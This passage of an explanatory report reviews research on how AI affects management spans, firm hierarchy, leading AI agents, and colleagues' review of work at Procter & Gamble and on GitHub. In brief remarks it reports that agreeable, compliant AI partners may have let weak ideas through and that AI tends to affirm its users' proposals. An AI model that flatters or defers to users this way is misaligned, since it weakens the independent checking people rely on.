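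Managers may also have different floors. Farach shows that, with a fixed pool of managers and simple rules for assigning workers and sharing revenue, the floors alone determine how unequal managers' pay becomes in the long run. A manager with a floor of 0.02 ends up with a team of 50, and one with a floor of 0.04 ends up with a team of 25. In Farach's main calibration, the first would earn about 57 percent more. If all managers have the same floor, differences in skill with AI tools create inequality for a while, but this inequality disappears as they all approach the same maximum team size.

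### What the floor may stand for

Farach ties the floor to "forks", points where work can go in materially different directions and nobody can easily try out the alternatives first. At a newspaper, for example, AI can write up the minor news items, but the editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story. If a firm can test several options in parallel and keep the best one, the decision no longer counts toward the floor, because computing power can replace judgment.

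Farach offers three interpretations of the floor, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. The floor may reflect uncertainty that affects everybody alike, because the facts that would settle the question don't exist yet. It may reflect judgment, so that better managers have lower floors. Or it may reflect accountability, when a particular person has to answer for the decision. AI with better judgment than the manager's could shrink a floor that reflects judgment, but a floor that reflects accountability would probably remain until the law, or the firm's owners and customers, accepted a decision that no person had made.

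Nobody has measured the floor. Farach assumes its size and how it varies with skill, and describes the paper's simulations as illustrations, not evidence about firms. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on decision points in software and research projects, provides the nearest evidence. Farach reports that the models chose correctly 62 percent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21 percent of the time when it would emerge only after much more work. That fits the idea of a floor. But advice drawn from earlier runs of the same tasks raised another agent's success rate from 15 to 34 percent, so a firm that keeps good records of past decisions might lower its floor. The test doesn't measure how much of a manager's time such decisions take.

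The maximum span also depends on the number of consequential decisions growing with the number of workers. If a manager instead spends a fixed fifth of the week on the department's budget, the largest possible team is a fifth smaller but can still grow without limit as AI improves. Farach suggests finding out which case applies by measuring whether managers' review time per subordinate persists as AI takes over the routine work. Researchers would have to define a consequential decision before looking at spans, because otherwise they could explain any span by adjusting the definition.

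Farach built the model for managers of people and says that applying it to people who supervise AI agents requires a separate test. Each agent may need monitoring, and somebody has to combine the agents' results, but it is uncertain whether this work grows in proportion to the number of agents, partly because that number is somewhat arbitrary. An accounts payable department could give 5,000 invoices to one agent or to 50 copies of it, and the manager would have about as many disputed invoices to settle either way. The floor might then depend on the number of disputes rather than the number of agents. An agent's benchmark score also doesn't show how much of the supervisor's time it will need.

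### Are firms getting flatter?

In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) inferred the number of management layers at 3,128 US public firms from online résumés covering 2016 to 2023. Their algorithm ranks jobs by the moves people make between them, and groups jobs into a layer when people tend to move sideways from one to another. To study AI, they followed 1,491 of these firms and compared each with itself over time, controlling for its size and for year-to-year changes common to all firms. A firm tended to have fewer layers when a larger share of its job postings involved AI.

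An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of AI postings, which would be very large for most firms, was associated with about 6 percent fewer layers, or less than one layer at a typical firm in the sample. The estimate is imprecise, and is significant at the 10 percent level but not the 5 percent level. Ewens and Giroud call the tests under-powered because layers rarely change within a firm and they had, on average, fewer than four years of data per firm. Comparing each firm with itself over time controls for its permanent characteristics, but a new chief executive who hires AI specialists and cuts management in the same year would produce the same pattern.

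In a revised version of the study, which covers 3,454 firms and 18.1 million employees, Ewens and Giroud again find that firms flattened after adopting AI. But they now put the average number of layers at six, instead of ten as in the earlier version. A revision this large makes the absolute numbers hard to trust, though comparisons within a firm may be more reliable.

*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) used résumés to compare US public firms outside the technology sector in 2010 and 2018. It measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. At firms where this share grew by one standard deviation more, the share of junior employees rose by 1.6 percent, while the shares of middle and senior managers fell by 0.8 and 0.7 percent. (These are probably percentage points,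 because the changes add up to nearly zero.) *Artificial intelligence and firm-level labor and organizational dynamics* (Ivanchev, 2023), a summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the same figures for the 2023 version of the paper.

Babina and colleagues controlled for industry and for firm and local characteristics as of 2010. They also found that a firm's initial mix of junior and senior staff did not predict its later investment in AI, so firms with few managers were probably not just keener on AI. Something else could still have driven both the investment in AI and the falling share of managers. Firms that invested in AI also grew faster, so their number of managers may not have fallen. The AI of those years mostly made predictions from data, which is quite different from an agent that runs a project.

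The newer evidence on generative AI conflicts. According to Xu and colleagues, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms adopting it cut junior employment by 9 to 10 percent within six quarters while senior employment barely changed. That leaves fewer juniors per senior, as Xu and colleagues' model predicts for the early stage. But Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched AI spending with workforce records at 21,559 US firms and found that among the heaviest spenders, total employment grew by about 10 percent after adoption and entry-level employment by 12 percent. Growing firms may buy more AI, so this isn't clear evidence that AI caused the hiring. Neither study measures how many people report to each manager.

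Gallup finds that the median US manager has five or six direct reports, and that this number has held steady. The average is higher and rising. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) reports Gallup data in which the average was 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and 50 percent more than in 2013. A minority of very large teams raises the average, with 13 percent of managers having 25 or more reports while two-thirds have fewer than ten. If AI has made coordination much easier, it has not yet led to larger teams for the typical manager.

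Other surveys rely on respondents' impressions. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites the consulting firm Korn Ferry's finding that about 41 percent of employees say their company cut management layers in the previous year. *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 521 HR and business leaders by the software vendor Betterworks. In that survey, 47 percent said that managers lead larger teams than three years ago, and only 10 percent expected AI to make managers less important. None of these figures separates the effect of AI from ordinary cost-cutting.

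*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* comes closer to testing the mechanism. It examines an older technology, software that people use to coordinate their tasks. Firms that adopted it hired fewer managers per non-manager and listed fewer required skills for new managers. The study attributes this to workers needing less supervision rather than to managers being able to supervise more people. That favors the view that cheaper coordination reduces the need for managers, though the software did none of the work that managers had to check.

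### How far to flatten

Firms have good reasons to cut layers of management. Managers who only relay information cost money and slow decisions down, and messages can be distorted at each layer. Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers had higher overheads and less revenue per employee, although they were also more profitable. In the revised study, flatter firms coped better with the shock of COVID-19. Manuel Hoffmann, who studied how programmers use generative AI, expects companies that use it to become more agile and need less middle management, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles*. If AI removes four-fifths of routine coordination, a firm that keeps every team at eight is probably paying for more managers than it needs.

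Wider spans cause problems even before the floor matters. Fortune (2026) argues that coaching and mentoring suffer first when a manager has 12 reports instead of six. Coaching and mentoring also help junior staff learn the work well enough to check it later. Gallup finds that managers become less engaged as their teams grow, though this depends on how well suited they are to managing. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) derives a condition for when AI should lead to fewer layers. A firm must be able to remove a layer without raising its total costs, which include the expected cost of errors and compliance failures as well as salaries.

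The decision floor suggests a further objection, inferred here from Farach's formula and not claimed by Farach. If a manager has more than 1/*f* reports, some consequential decisions will not be properly examined, however good the AI is at everything else. In the example, a manager with 80 reports has 30 minutes a week for each of them, but the decisions about each need 48. Even if AI did all the routine coordination, more than a third of that examination would not happen.

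A firm can run into trouble well before that point. Suppose it estimates that AI has removed four-fifths of all supervision, overlooks the floor, and sets its spans at 40. Routine coordination then takes up 84 percent of each manager's week, which leaves 16 percent for decisions that need 80 percent. If managers do the routine work first because people are waiting for answers, those decisions get only a fifth of the examination they need. Managers can still approve all of them on time, so nothing in the firm's workflow would show that the approvals had turned into interface work until one of the bad decisions became expensive.

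This argument fails if the floor is close to zero, or if somebody else examines the decisions. A firm can let its workers make the decisions themselves, which is reasonable when they have the knowledge and the time. If the subordinates are AI agents, doing this removes the human check. A firm can also hire more managers. Farach notes that the floor then adds a cost but no longer limits how much the firm can do. The 10,000 workers in the example would still need about 200 managers.

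A firm that is assigning more direct reports to each manager could track how long managers spend on each consequential decision and what share of planted errors they catch. If neither measure falls when managers have 25 direct reports, the firm has evidence that it cut only routine coordination. If managers spend less time on each decision and miss more errors while approving as many decisions as before, they probably have too many direct reports.

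## Whether skill at leading people carries over to AI agents

In Deming's model, workers carry their social skill from one partner to the next. If that holds for AI partners too, a firm could put its best managers of people in charge of its AI agents. Two large experiments bear on this question and seem at first to disagree. In one, people who led human groups well also led AI agents well. In the other, friendly conversation was associated with higher output when both partners were human, but with an AI partner it made no difference to output and was associated with lower quality.

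### Leading three followers through a puzzle

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had 249 people lead groups of three followers through "hidden profile" puzzles, in which the group as a whole has enough information to find the answer but no single member does. The leader could send text messages to any follower, while followers could write only to the leader. The leader had to collect the clues before time ran out and then give the answer.

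In one puzzle, the group must identify a strange fish, which may be a Blackfish, Bluefish, Redfish, Yellowfish or Greenfish. In a simplified version, everyone has a report that the fish lacks yellow spotted scales, which rules out the Yellowfish. Only one follower has a clue that rules out the Redfish, and only a second has a clue that rules out the Bluefish. The third knows only that Greenfish migrate in search of food, which is true but rules nothing out. The right answer is then a 50 percent chance of Blackfish and a 50 percent chance of Greenfish. A leader who never hears from the second follower will divide the chances among three species and score lower. The real puzzles had more clues and a second question, about which virus the fish had caught.

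Every leader worked with six human groups and six groups of AI followers, a day or two apart, and about half the leaders started with the humans. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the AI followers and received instructions much like those given to the human followers. Weidmann and colleagues wrote new puzzles so that the model could not have seen the solutions in training.

A single group's score says little about its leader, because the followers may have been unusually sharp or unusually slow. Weidmann and colleagues therefore assigned leaders to human groups at random, six times over, so that luck with followers would mostly average out. They also wanted to separate leadership from being good at puzzles. Before the group work, they tested how fast each leader typed, how well the leader solved similar puzzles alone, and the leader's fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about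 unfamiliar patterns). They then fitted

*G* = *γX* + *ε*

where *G* is a group's score, *X* stands for the leader's hard skills, and *ε* is whatever those skills don't explain. A leader's leadership skill is the average of *ε* over the six groups. The calculation for the AI groups is the same, although luck with followers matters less there because one model plays them all.

Replacing an average leader with one who was a standard deviation better raised a group's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, or 0.55 after adjusting for hard skills. The effect was similar with AI and human followers. A chart in NBER's *Leadership Skills* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, puts it at about 0.67 with AI agents and 0.61 with people before the adjustment. A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53 percent of the problems, and a leader one standard deviation below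 average solved 10 percent. When two of a question's five answers were still possible, the typical good leader put 83 percent of the probability on those two, and the typical bad leader put 46 percent. Blind guessing would put 40 percent there, so the bad leaders learned very little from their followers.

People who led human groups well also tended to lead AI groups well. The correlation between leaders' scores with the two kinds of group was 0.81 (95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88). Adjusting for hard skills lowered it to 0.69 (0.57 to 0.81). Both figures are corrected for noise in the tests. Without that correction, they are 0.67 and 0.52.

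A correlation of 0.69 means that the two leadership scores share about half their variation, which is a lot for two tests of a social skill. It may somewhat overstate how far leadership carries over. The measures of hard skill are short (each leader solved only three puzzles alone), so some puzzle skill probably remains in both scores and raises the correlation. Both tests also use the same kind of puzzle. Nobody has yet checked whether the AI test predicts how well people lead at work, which Weidmann and colleagues call a crucial next step.

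Random assignment shows that leaders matter, but it can't identify which of their habits are responsible. To look for those habits, Weidmann and colleagues examined how leaders' messages correlated with their leadership scores. The table gives the difference in leadership score, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more of each behavior. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06.

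| Leader's behavior | With human followers | With AI followers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing more words | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Asking more questions | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| More turns in the conversation | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Saying "we" and "us" more often | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Expressing more positive emotion | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Asking questions and taking frequent turns correlated with success about as strongly with AI followers as with human ones. The total amount a leader said didn't correlate with success in either setting. Positive emotion was the best predictor with people and a much weaker one with AI. Weidmann and colleagues conclude that it helped only with humans, but the evidence is a little less clear, because the AI estimate is positive and nearly significant, and the gap of 0.13 between the two estimates could be due to chance. Skill at reading emotions from faces follows a similar pattern, correlating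 with the total score at 0.45 with human followers and 0.37 with AI followers, a difference that could also be due to chance. AI followers have no faces to read, so the test presumably measures some broader ability to work out what others are thinking.

### Making ads with a person or an AI

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied people working as partners with AI rather than leading it. They recruited 2,234 people to write online ads for a think tank's annual report, then randomly assigned 1,258 to an AI partner and paired the other 976 with one another. Each pair had 40 minutes to work, using a chat window and a shared workspace where both partners could edit text and choose or generate pictures. The AI partner, again GPT-4o, could do all of this but could not submit ads. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI until the end, but 94.5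 percent of those with an AI partner had worked it out.

Chance decided who got which partner, so the partner caused the differences between the two groups. People with an AI partner submitted about 5.8 ads each, 50 percent more than the 3.9 of those with a human partner. But a human pair has two workers and submitted 7.6 ads in the same time, so human-AI teams submitted 24 percent fewer ads than human pairs. Human pairs also had an extra step, because both partners had to confirm each submission, and this may account for part of the 50 percent. Unlike the field experiment at Procter & Gamble, this experiment had no participants who worked alone, so it can't show whether the AI sped people up or a human partner slowed them down.

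A separate panel of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images, and their ads were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Neither kind of team did better overall, and the estimates rule out a difference in click rates of more than about 6 percent in either direction. Each extra point for text went with about 3.5 percent more clicks, so the human-AI teams' 0.32-point lead corresponds to a gain of only about 1 percent.

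People with an AI partner also sent 56 percent more messages and made 73 percent fewer edits to the text themselves than people with a human partner. The AI wrote 58 percent of the text, whereas each person in a human pair necessarily writes 50 percent on average. Ju and Aral used a language model to sort the messages by purpose. With an AI partner, the share of messages about the task was 24 percent higher, and the share of social or emotional messages was 19 percent lower. For example, people gave the AI instructions, while human pairs apologized for going to get coffee and discussed whether to use blue or green.

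The evidence that rapport helps with people but not with AI is weaker. Ju and Aral didn't tell participants how to talk, so they could only compare those who chatted more with those who chatted less. In human pairs, having messages that were 10 percentage points more social and emotional went with submitting 0.42 more ads. With an AI partner, the same difference went with 0.06 fewer ads, which is indistinguishable from zero. The abstract nevertheless describes these teams as less productive. The evidence on quality is firmer. With an AI partner, the same difference went with ratings about 0.04 points lower for both text and images.

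Ju and Aral also report the reverse pattern for talk about the task, which was associated with better ads in human-AI teams and with fewer and worse ads in human pairs. This is largely the same finding, because nearly every message was either social or about the task. The effect is also small. Even if conversation style caused the differences in quality, the shift away from social talk would explain only about a seventh of the human-AI teams' advantage in text quality.

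Causation could also run the other way, or a third factor could cause both. Someone whose AI partner keeps making poor suggestions may vent about it, and those messages would count as emotional. People used to chatbots may write both terser messages and better ads. Ju and Aral call these analyses post hoc and correlational, though their abstract says that interpersonal communication "improved productivity" in human teams.

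### Questions may carry over without rapport

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because an AI partner can change how everyone talks without changing who does well. Weidmann and colleagues had each person lead both humans and AI agents, and tested whether the same people did best with both. Ju and Aral gave each person only one partner, so their results can't show whether the people who worked best with a human would also have worked best with an AI.

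The tasks also require different kinds of communication. In the fish puzzle, the followers know things that the leader can learn only by asking. The AI ad partner could see the brief, the draft and the current image, so it had little private information for questions to uncover. People instead had to give it clear directions and judge the result.

Rapport may be less useful with AI agents than with people, who sometimes keep quiet about a mistake or a half-formed idea for fear of looking foolish. A warm leader makes it safer for them to speak up, but Ju and Aral note that an AI doesn't take offense or need encouragement. An AI agent may still leave out something important, but kindness is unlikely to fix that. The results for "we" and "us" complicate this explanation, since these words were associated with success about equally in both settings. They may reflect joint planning more than warmth.

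Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, offer more direct evidence on what may carry over. They reanalyzed existing data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with the help of either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. In their model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

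Pr(correct) = 1/(1 + exp[−(ability − difficulty)])

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. In their model, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time, and someone one unit better gets it right 73 percent of the time. Using two abilities predicted people's answers much better than using one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, but that estimate relies on three solo questions per person. Among people who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Working with AI therefore looks like a partly separate skill, though how separate is uncertain.

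Riedl and Weidmann then looked for signs of "theory of mind", the capacity to work out what somebody else knows and intends. A language model scored each person's messages from 0 to 5. Messages earned points if they gave the AI information it lacked, asked it to justify itself, or suggested that it might be wrong. People with higher scores did better with AI, but the scores had no clear link to how well people did alone. The extra benefit with AI was 0.65 units of ability per point, though the 95 percent interval, from 0.02 to 1.26, only just excludes zero.

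This first score also gave credit for rapport, such as saying hello and thank you. Riedl and Weidmann repeated the analysis with a narrower score that covered only reasoning about what the AI knows and can do. The estimate rose to 1.53 because people differ less on the narrower score. A typical difference between people, one standard deviation, is associated with about 0.6 units on either version. The score therefore predicts almost as well without the pleasantries, which fits the idea that rapport adds little with AI but is not evidence that politeness does harm.

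People also got better responses from the AI on questions where their messages showed more of this reasoning than usual for them. A fixed trait, such as long experience with chatbots, can't easily explain that. But a clear message may get a good response even if its writer didn't think about what the AI knows, and Riedl and Weidmann say they can't establish cause and effect.

The only randomized evidence on social style concerns the AI's manner, not the human's. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly instructed the AI partners in the ad experiment to be high or low on each of five personality traits. Some combinations produced clearly worse ads. Conscientious people did 0.29 standard deviations worse with an agreeable AI, and extraverted people did 0.39 worse with a conscientious one. In the three worst combinations, the AI questioned its partner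 slightly less and took direction slightly more. Ju and Aral suggest that a compliant AI may have let weak ideas through.

This second paper covers the same 1,258 people with AI partners, so it doesn't replicate the first. Ju and Aral (2026) describe the software behind both papers in *Pairit*. They disclose that they co-founded the company that maintains the software, and say that outside laboratories are only now getting access to rerun such experiments. There seems to be no independent replication of the leadership experiment either. Riedl and Weidmann's study comes closest, but it shares an author with that experiment and uses a different task.

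### Catching an AI's errors

Neither experiment tested whether people who lead AI well also catch its mistakes. In the hidden-profile puzzles, some clues are irrelevant but none are false, so a leader who draws out the followers' clues and combines them correctly gets a perfect score without needing to doubt any of them.

The ad experiment looks more like oversight, because only the human could submit the work. But Ju and Aral planted no errors, and the raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", not whether it was true. An ad that misdescribed the think tank's report could have scored well. The 73 percent drop in editing could mean that people read the AI's text carefully and found little to change, or that they barely read it. The AI's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the minutes around people's praise for its work. That would be sensible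 delegation if the AI deserved the praise, but the data don't show whether it did.

Riedl and Weidmann address the question more directly, since their problems have right answers and the AI often got them wrong. They used their fitted model to simulate each person's answers with and without help, and estimate that GPT-4o turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6 percent of cases, and Llama in 12.3 percent. Llama did more harm mainly because it was wrong more often, on 58 percent of questions compared with 31 percent for GPT-4o. More than half of the harm with GPT-4o occurred on questions where its advice was right, so some people evidently misunderstood or rejected good advice.

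Some participants wrote down an answer before consulting the AI, which allows a more direct check. In 1,395 cases, their answer differed from the AI's and one of the two was correct. Riedl and Weidmann added the rate at which people kept their own answer when it was right to the rate at which they switched when the AI was right. Someone who kept their own answer 60 percent of the time, regardless of which was right, would score 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and a perfect judge would score 2. The participants scored 1.47, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, about halfway between none and perfect.

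Skill at working with AI seems to include some checking of its answers. People who gained most from the AI on questions it could usually solve also tended to gain most on questions it usually failed (correlation 0.80). But the skill helped more on questions the AI tended to get right. Riedl and Weidmann point out that one would expect the opposite if the skill consisted mainly of correcting the AI's failures. A person can be very good at getting useful work out of an AI but only moderately good at noticing its mistakes.

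These results also measure error detection only indirectly. Riedl and Weidmann count the AI as right or wrong on a question based on separate tests without a human. In the conversation with the user, it may have given a different answer, perhaps because the user asked a better question. An improvement on a question the AI usually fails could therefore mean the user caught an error, or that the AI never made it.

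People do worse when the AI just presents its answer. Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,338 people received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and 283 worked alone. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it, by an average of 11 to 14 percentage points depending on the task. The tasks and the AI differed from those in the chat data, so the lack of conversation may not be the only reason. But a manager who receives an agent's finished memo is in much the same position as these participants, with little chance to use any skill at asking questions.

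Experience managing people might still help with checking on agents. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of programmers who run several coding agents at once, a senior engineering manager described using habits from team stand-up meetings with the agents, checking whether an agent was approaching the task sensibly as well as making progress. That is one person's account, and the study calls it an open question whether training in human management practices makes people better at supervising agents.

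A firm also should not rely on volunteers to lead AI agents. Weidmann and colleagues asked the leaders in their study how keen they would be to lead a team of AI agents, and those who were keenest tended to overrate their own performance. The correlation was 0.29, about the same as for leading people. Leaders who judged their own performance accurately tended to get better results, though this link was weak with AI followers.

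A small change to the leadership experiment would test error detection. In some groups, researchers could have one follower report a false clue that conflicts with another follower's report, then count how often the leader notices and asks again. Doing this with both human and AI followers would let them compare each leader's error detection rate with the leadership score that Weidmann and colleagues already measure. Wiles and colleagues studied error detection directly in their experiment with HR and finance managers, but a firm choosing supervisors for its agents would also want to know whether its best leaders are the ones who find errors.

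## Workers who consult AI instead of colleagues

An employee who is stuck can ask a colleague or an AI. The AI answers at once and takes up nobody else's time, so the employee gets some of the benefit of Deming's task trading without the loss that comes with it. But a colleague may also notice that the plan is bad. Two large studies, one at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and one of open-source programmers, examined what happens when AI replaces some of the contact between peers. The tools they tested date from 2022 to 2024 and are now outdated. Newer evidence is available on how AI has affected the people who check open-source code.

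### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

New products at Procter & Gamble usually begin with a very small team drawn from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side. Senior executives said that the two groups had trouble finding times to meet, and that cultural divides between the departments could lower the quality of the work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested whether generative AI could reduce these problems.

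In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, the researchers randomly assigned professionals to work alone or with a partner from the other department, with or without AI. This 2×2 design separates what a colleague adds from what AI adds. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming, and those with the best proposals would present them to the unit's leaders. The AI groups had an hour's training and used a chatbot built on GPT-4. Experts then rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how.

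The results below come from the published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* in *Organization Science*, which covers all 791 people who finished the workshop. The working paper analyzed only the 776 who completed every survey. Quality and emotions are reported in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI.

| Condition | Proposals | Quality | Rated in the top tenth | Change in positive emotions | Change in negative emotions |
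|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 | +0.14 |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 | −0.24 |

Working with a colleague raised quality by about 6 percent, and working with AI raised it by about 10 percent. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that one person with AI matched two people without it. Based on the published standard errors, the person with AI could have done between 0.09 standard deviations worse and 0.35 better than the pair, so "at least about as good" is a fair summary.

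Dell'Acqua and colleagues also estimate how much of AI's benefit came from replacing a colleague. AI raised the scores of people working alone by 0.37 and the scores of pairs by only 0.15. They reason that 0.15, or 40 percent of the gain, reflects help that pairs needed too, and that the other 60 percent reflects AI doing what a partner would otherwise have done. They call this split indicative, and it is very uncertain because the true gain for pairs could be zero or as large as 0.37.

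Pairs working with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth. But a company could instead have two employees work separately, each with AI. If their chances were independent, at least one of their two proposals would reach the top tenth about 15 percent of the time, the same as for the pair. The company would then need someone to recognize the better proposal.

AI also narrowed the gap between departments. R&D staff working alone without AI leaned toward technical proposals and commercial staff toward market-oriented ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. People whose jobs seldom involve new products gained 0.32 standard deviations from AI when they worked alone, but almost nothing from being paired with each other without it.

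The evidence on what happened inside pairs is weaker. Without AI, pairs' proposals tended to be either technical or commercial, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the more influential partner's view won. With AI, more proposals fell in between. The bimodality coefficient, which is higher when data form two clusters, was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it. A flat distribution scores about 0.555, so the proposals from pairs without AI were barely split into two groups. AI-assisted proposals also resembled one another more, which could matter to a company that wants a wide range of ideas.

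The results on emotion come from surveys before and after the task. People who worked alone with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than people in pairs without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Anxiety, frustration and distress fell among AI users. These are reactions to a single day with a new tool. Participants had also enrolled to learn about generative AI, so those who spent the day without it may have found it duller.

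### What a colleague adds besides ideas

Suppose a marketer in the grooming unit proposes a razor with a scented strip in the handle. A colleague from R&D might suggest a better scent, but might also object that the glue fails in a hot shower, that the supplier has stopped making the material, or that customers disliked something similar six years ago. An AI can raise objections if asked, but it can't draw on facts that nobody wrote down or gave it. The colleague therefore has independent information about the proposal, which meaningful oversight requires. The colleague can also commit R&D to helping with the proposal or refuse to back it.

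The experiment did not measure any of this directly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues transcribed the pairs' conversations, but their article does not report how many objections the pairs raised or how often an objection led them to change or drop a proposal.

The closest evidence is about how well people chose among their own ideas. Participants listed five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked the experts' top-rated idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for participants with AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. Given the number of proposals in each group, the true gap is probably between 2 and 24 percentage points. AI users still ended up with better ideas on average, because the five they chose from were better.

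Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to affirm what its users propose, while human teammates bring friction and dissent. Their results complicate this explanation, because pairs with AI also had a human colleague in the conversation, yet chose ideas no better than individuals with AI. Perhaps the partners talked less to each other once they had a chatbot, or knew the ideas less well because they hadn't thought of them. AI didn't make people overconfident about the final product either. Participants with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth.

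The experts saw no significant difference in feasibility between the groups, so AI users were not obviously submitting unworkable plans. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues could not follow the proposals into development, where plans that look feasible can still fail. Procter & Gamble helped design the experiment, employs several of the authors, and gave money to the Harvard institute behind it, though the authors say they kept full intellectual independence.

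### Free Copilot for some programmers

Anyone may read, use and change open-source software. Most of it is on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft, where each project has maintainers who decide what goes into the code. To change something, an outsider copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposal that a maintainer can review and then accept ("merge") or reject. People with write access can also upload ("push") changes directly.

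In June 2022, GitHub released Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. It cost $10 a month but was free for maintainers of the most popular projects. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used this offer to study how AI changes the way programmers divide their time. A simple comparison of Copilot users with non-users would be misleading, because keen programmers might both write more code and try new tools sooner.

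The researchers used a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just on either side of a cutoff. GitHub ranked projects by a secret formula, and maintainers of projects above a certain rank qualified for free Copilot. GitHub's *Inside the research*, an interview with two of the researchers, illustrates this with an imaginary list of a million projects, of which the top 500,000 qualify. Projects 499,999 and 500,001 are practically alike, except that only the first project's maintainers are offered free Copilot, so a difference in how the maintainers work is probably due to the offer.

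For developers within 100 places of the real cutoff, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*E* + *β*₂*R* + *β*₃(*E* × *R*) + *ε*

Here *Y* is an outcome such as the share of a developer's recorded activity that goes to coding, *R* is the project's distance from the cutoff, and *E* is 1 for developers who qualify and 0 for the rest. The equation fits a straight line on each side of the cutoff, and *β*₁ is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. It measures the effect of qualifying for free Copilot, averaged over everyone who qualified, including those who never used it.

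In the first year, coding rose by 5.4 percentage points from a baseline of about 43 percent of activity, and project management fell by 10 points from about 40 percent. (*Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, a 2025 research brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives these as changes of 5.4 and 10 percent, which makes them look much smaller.) The effects later weakened and settled at about 2.5 percent of the baseline for coding and 8 percent for project management.

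Developers who qualified also worked in projects with 17 fewer peers, from a baseline of 22. Part of this drop reflects a move to smaller projects, since they joined about 15 more projects that were new to them. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that people who could solve a problem with Copilot no longer had to ask someone else.

Copilot use alone can't easily explain the size of these effects. About 16 percent of the developers who qualified used Copilot at least once in the first year, compared with 10 percent of those who just missed out. If the other 84 percent carried on as before, the users would have had to cut project management's share of their activity by about 62 percentage points each to lower the group's average by 10, but that share was only about 40 percent to begin with.

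Everyone who maintained a qualifying project could get Copilot, so the effect may have spread to colleagues who didn't use it. GitHub's records may also have missed some Copilot use. The two groups may have differed in another way, although Hoffmann and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in developers' followers, achievements or share of their projects' code. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than its size. GitHub, which sells Copilot, helped fund the study and employs one of its authors.

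### When less coordination means less checking

*Generative AI and Distributed Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists what the "project management" category covers: work on "issues" (bug reports and requests), such as labeling them, assigning them to people and closing them; asking others to review code; and reviewing other people's pull requests.

Both kinds of review activity fell among developers who qualified for free Copilot. They also pushed more code directly and opened slightly fewer pull requests. Hoffmann and colleagues present this as a way around "collaboration frictions", which is reasonable if a developer no longer has to wait two days for an answer to a simple question. But a pull request gives a second person the chance to find a mistake before the code goes in. Developers who push directly may lose that check, so less coordination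 work in these data can also mean less checking.

Less checking does little harm if the code contains fewer mistakes. Critical security vulnerabilities were about a third less common in projects that qualified, which is evidence against a collapse in quality. However, this measure includes only serious flaws that somebody found and reported. The study did not examine the code itself, so it can't show whether developers skipped reviews that would have caught mistakes.

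### More code for maintainers to review

The comparison at the cutoff also does not capture the effect of everyone else getting AI. Maintainers on both sides of the cutoff received pull requests from the same pool of outsiders, so a general increase in submissions would affect both groups equally and drop out of the estimate. That increase was very large by 2026. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June.

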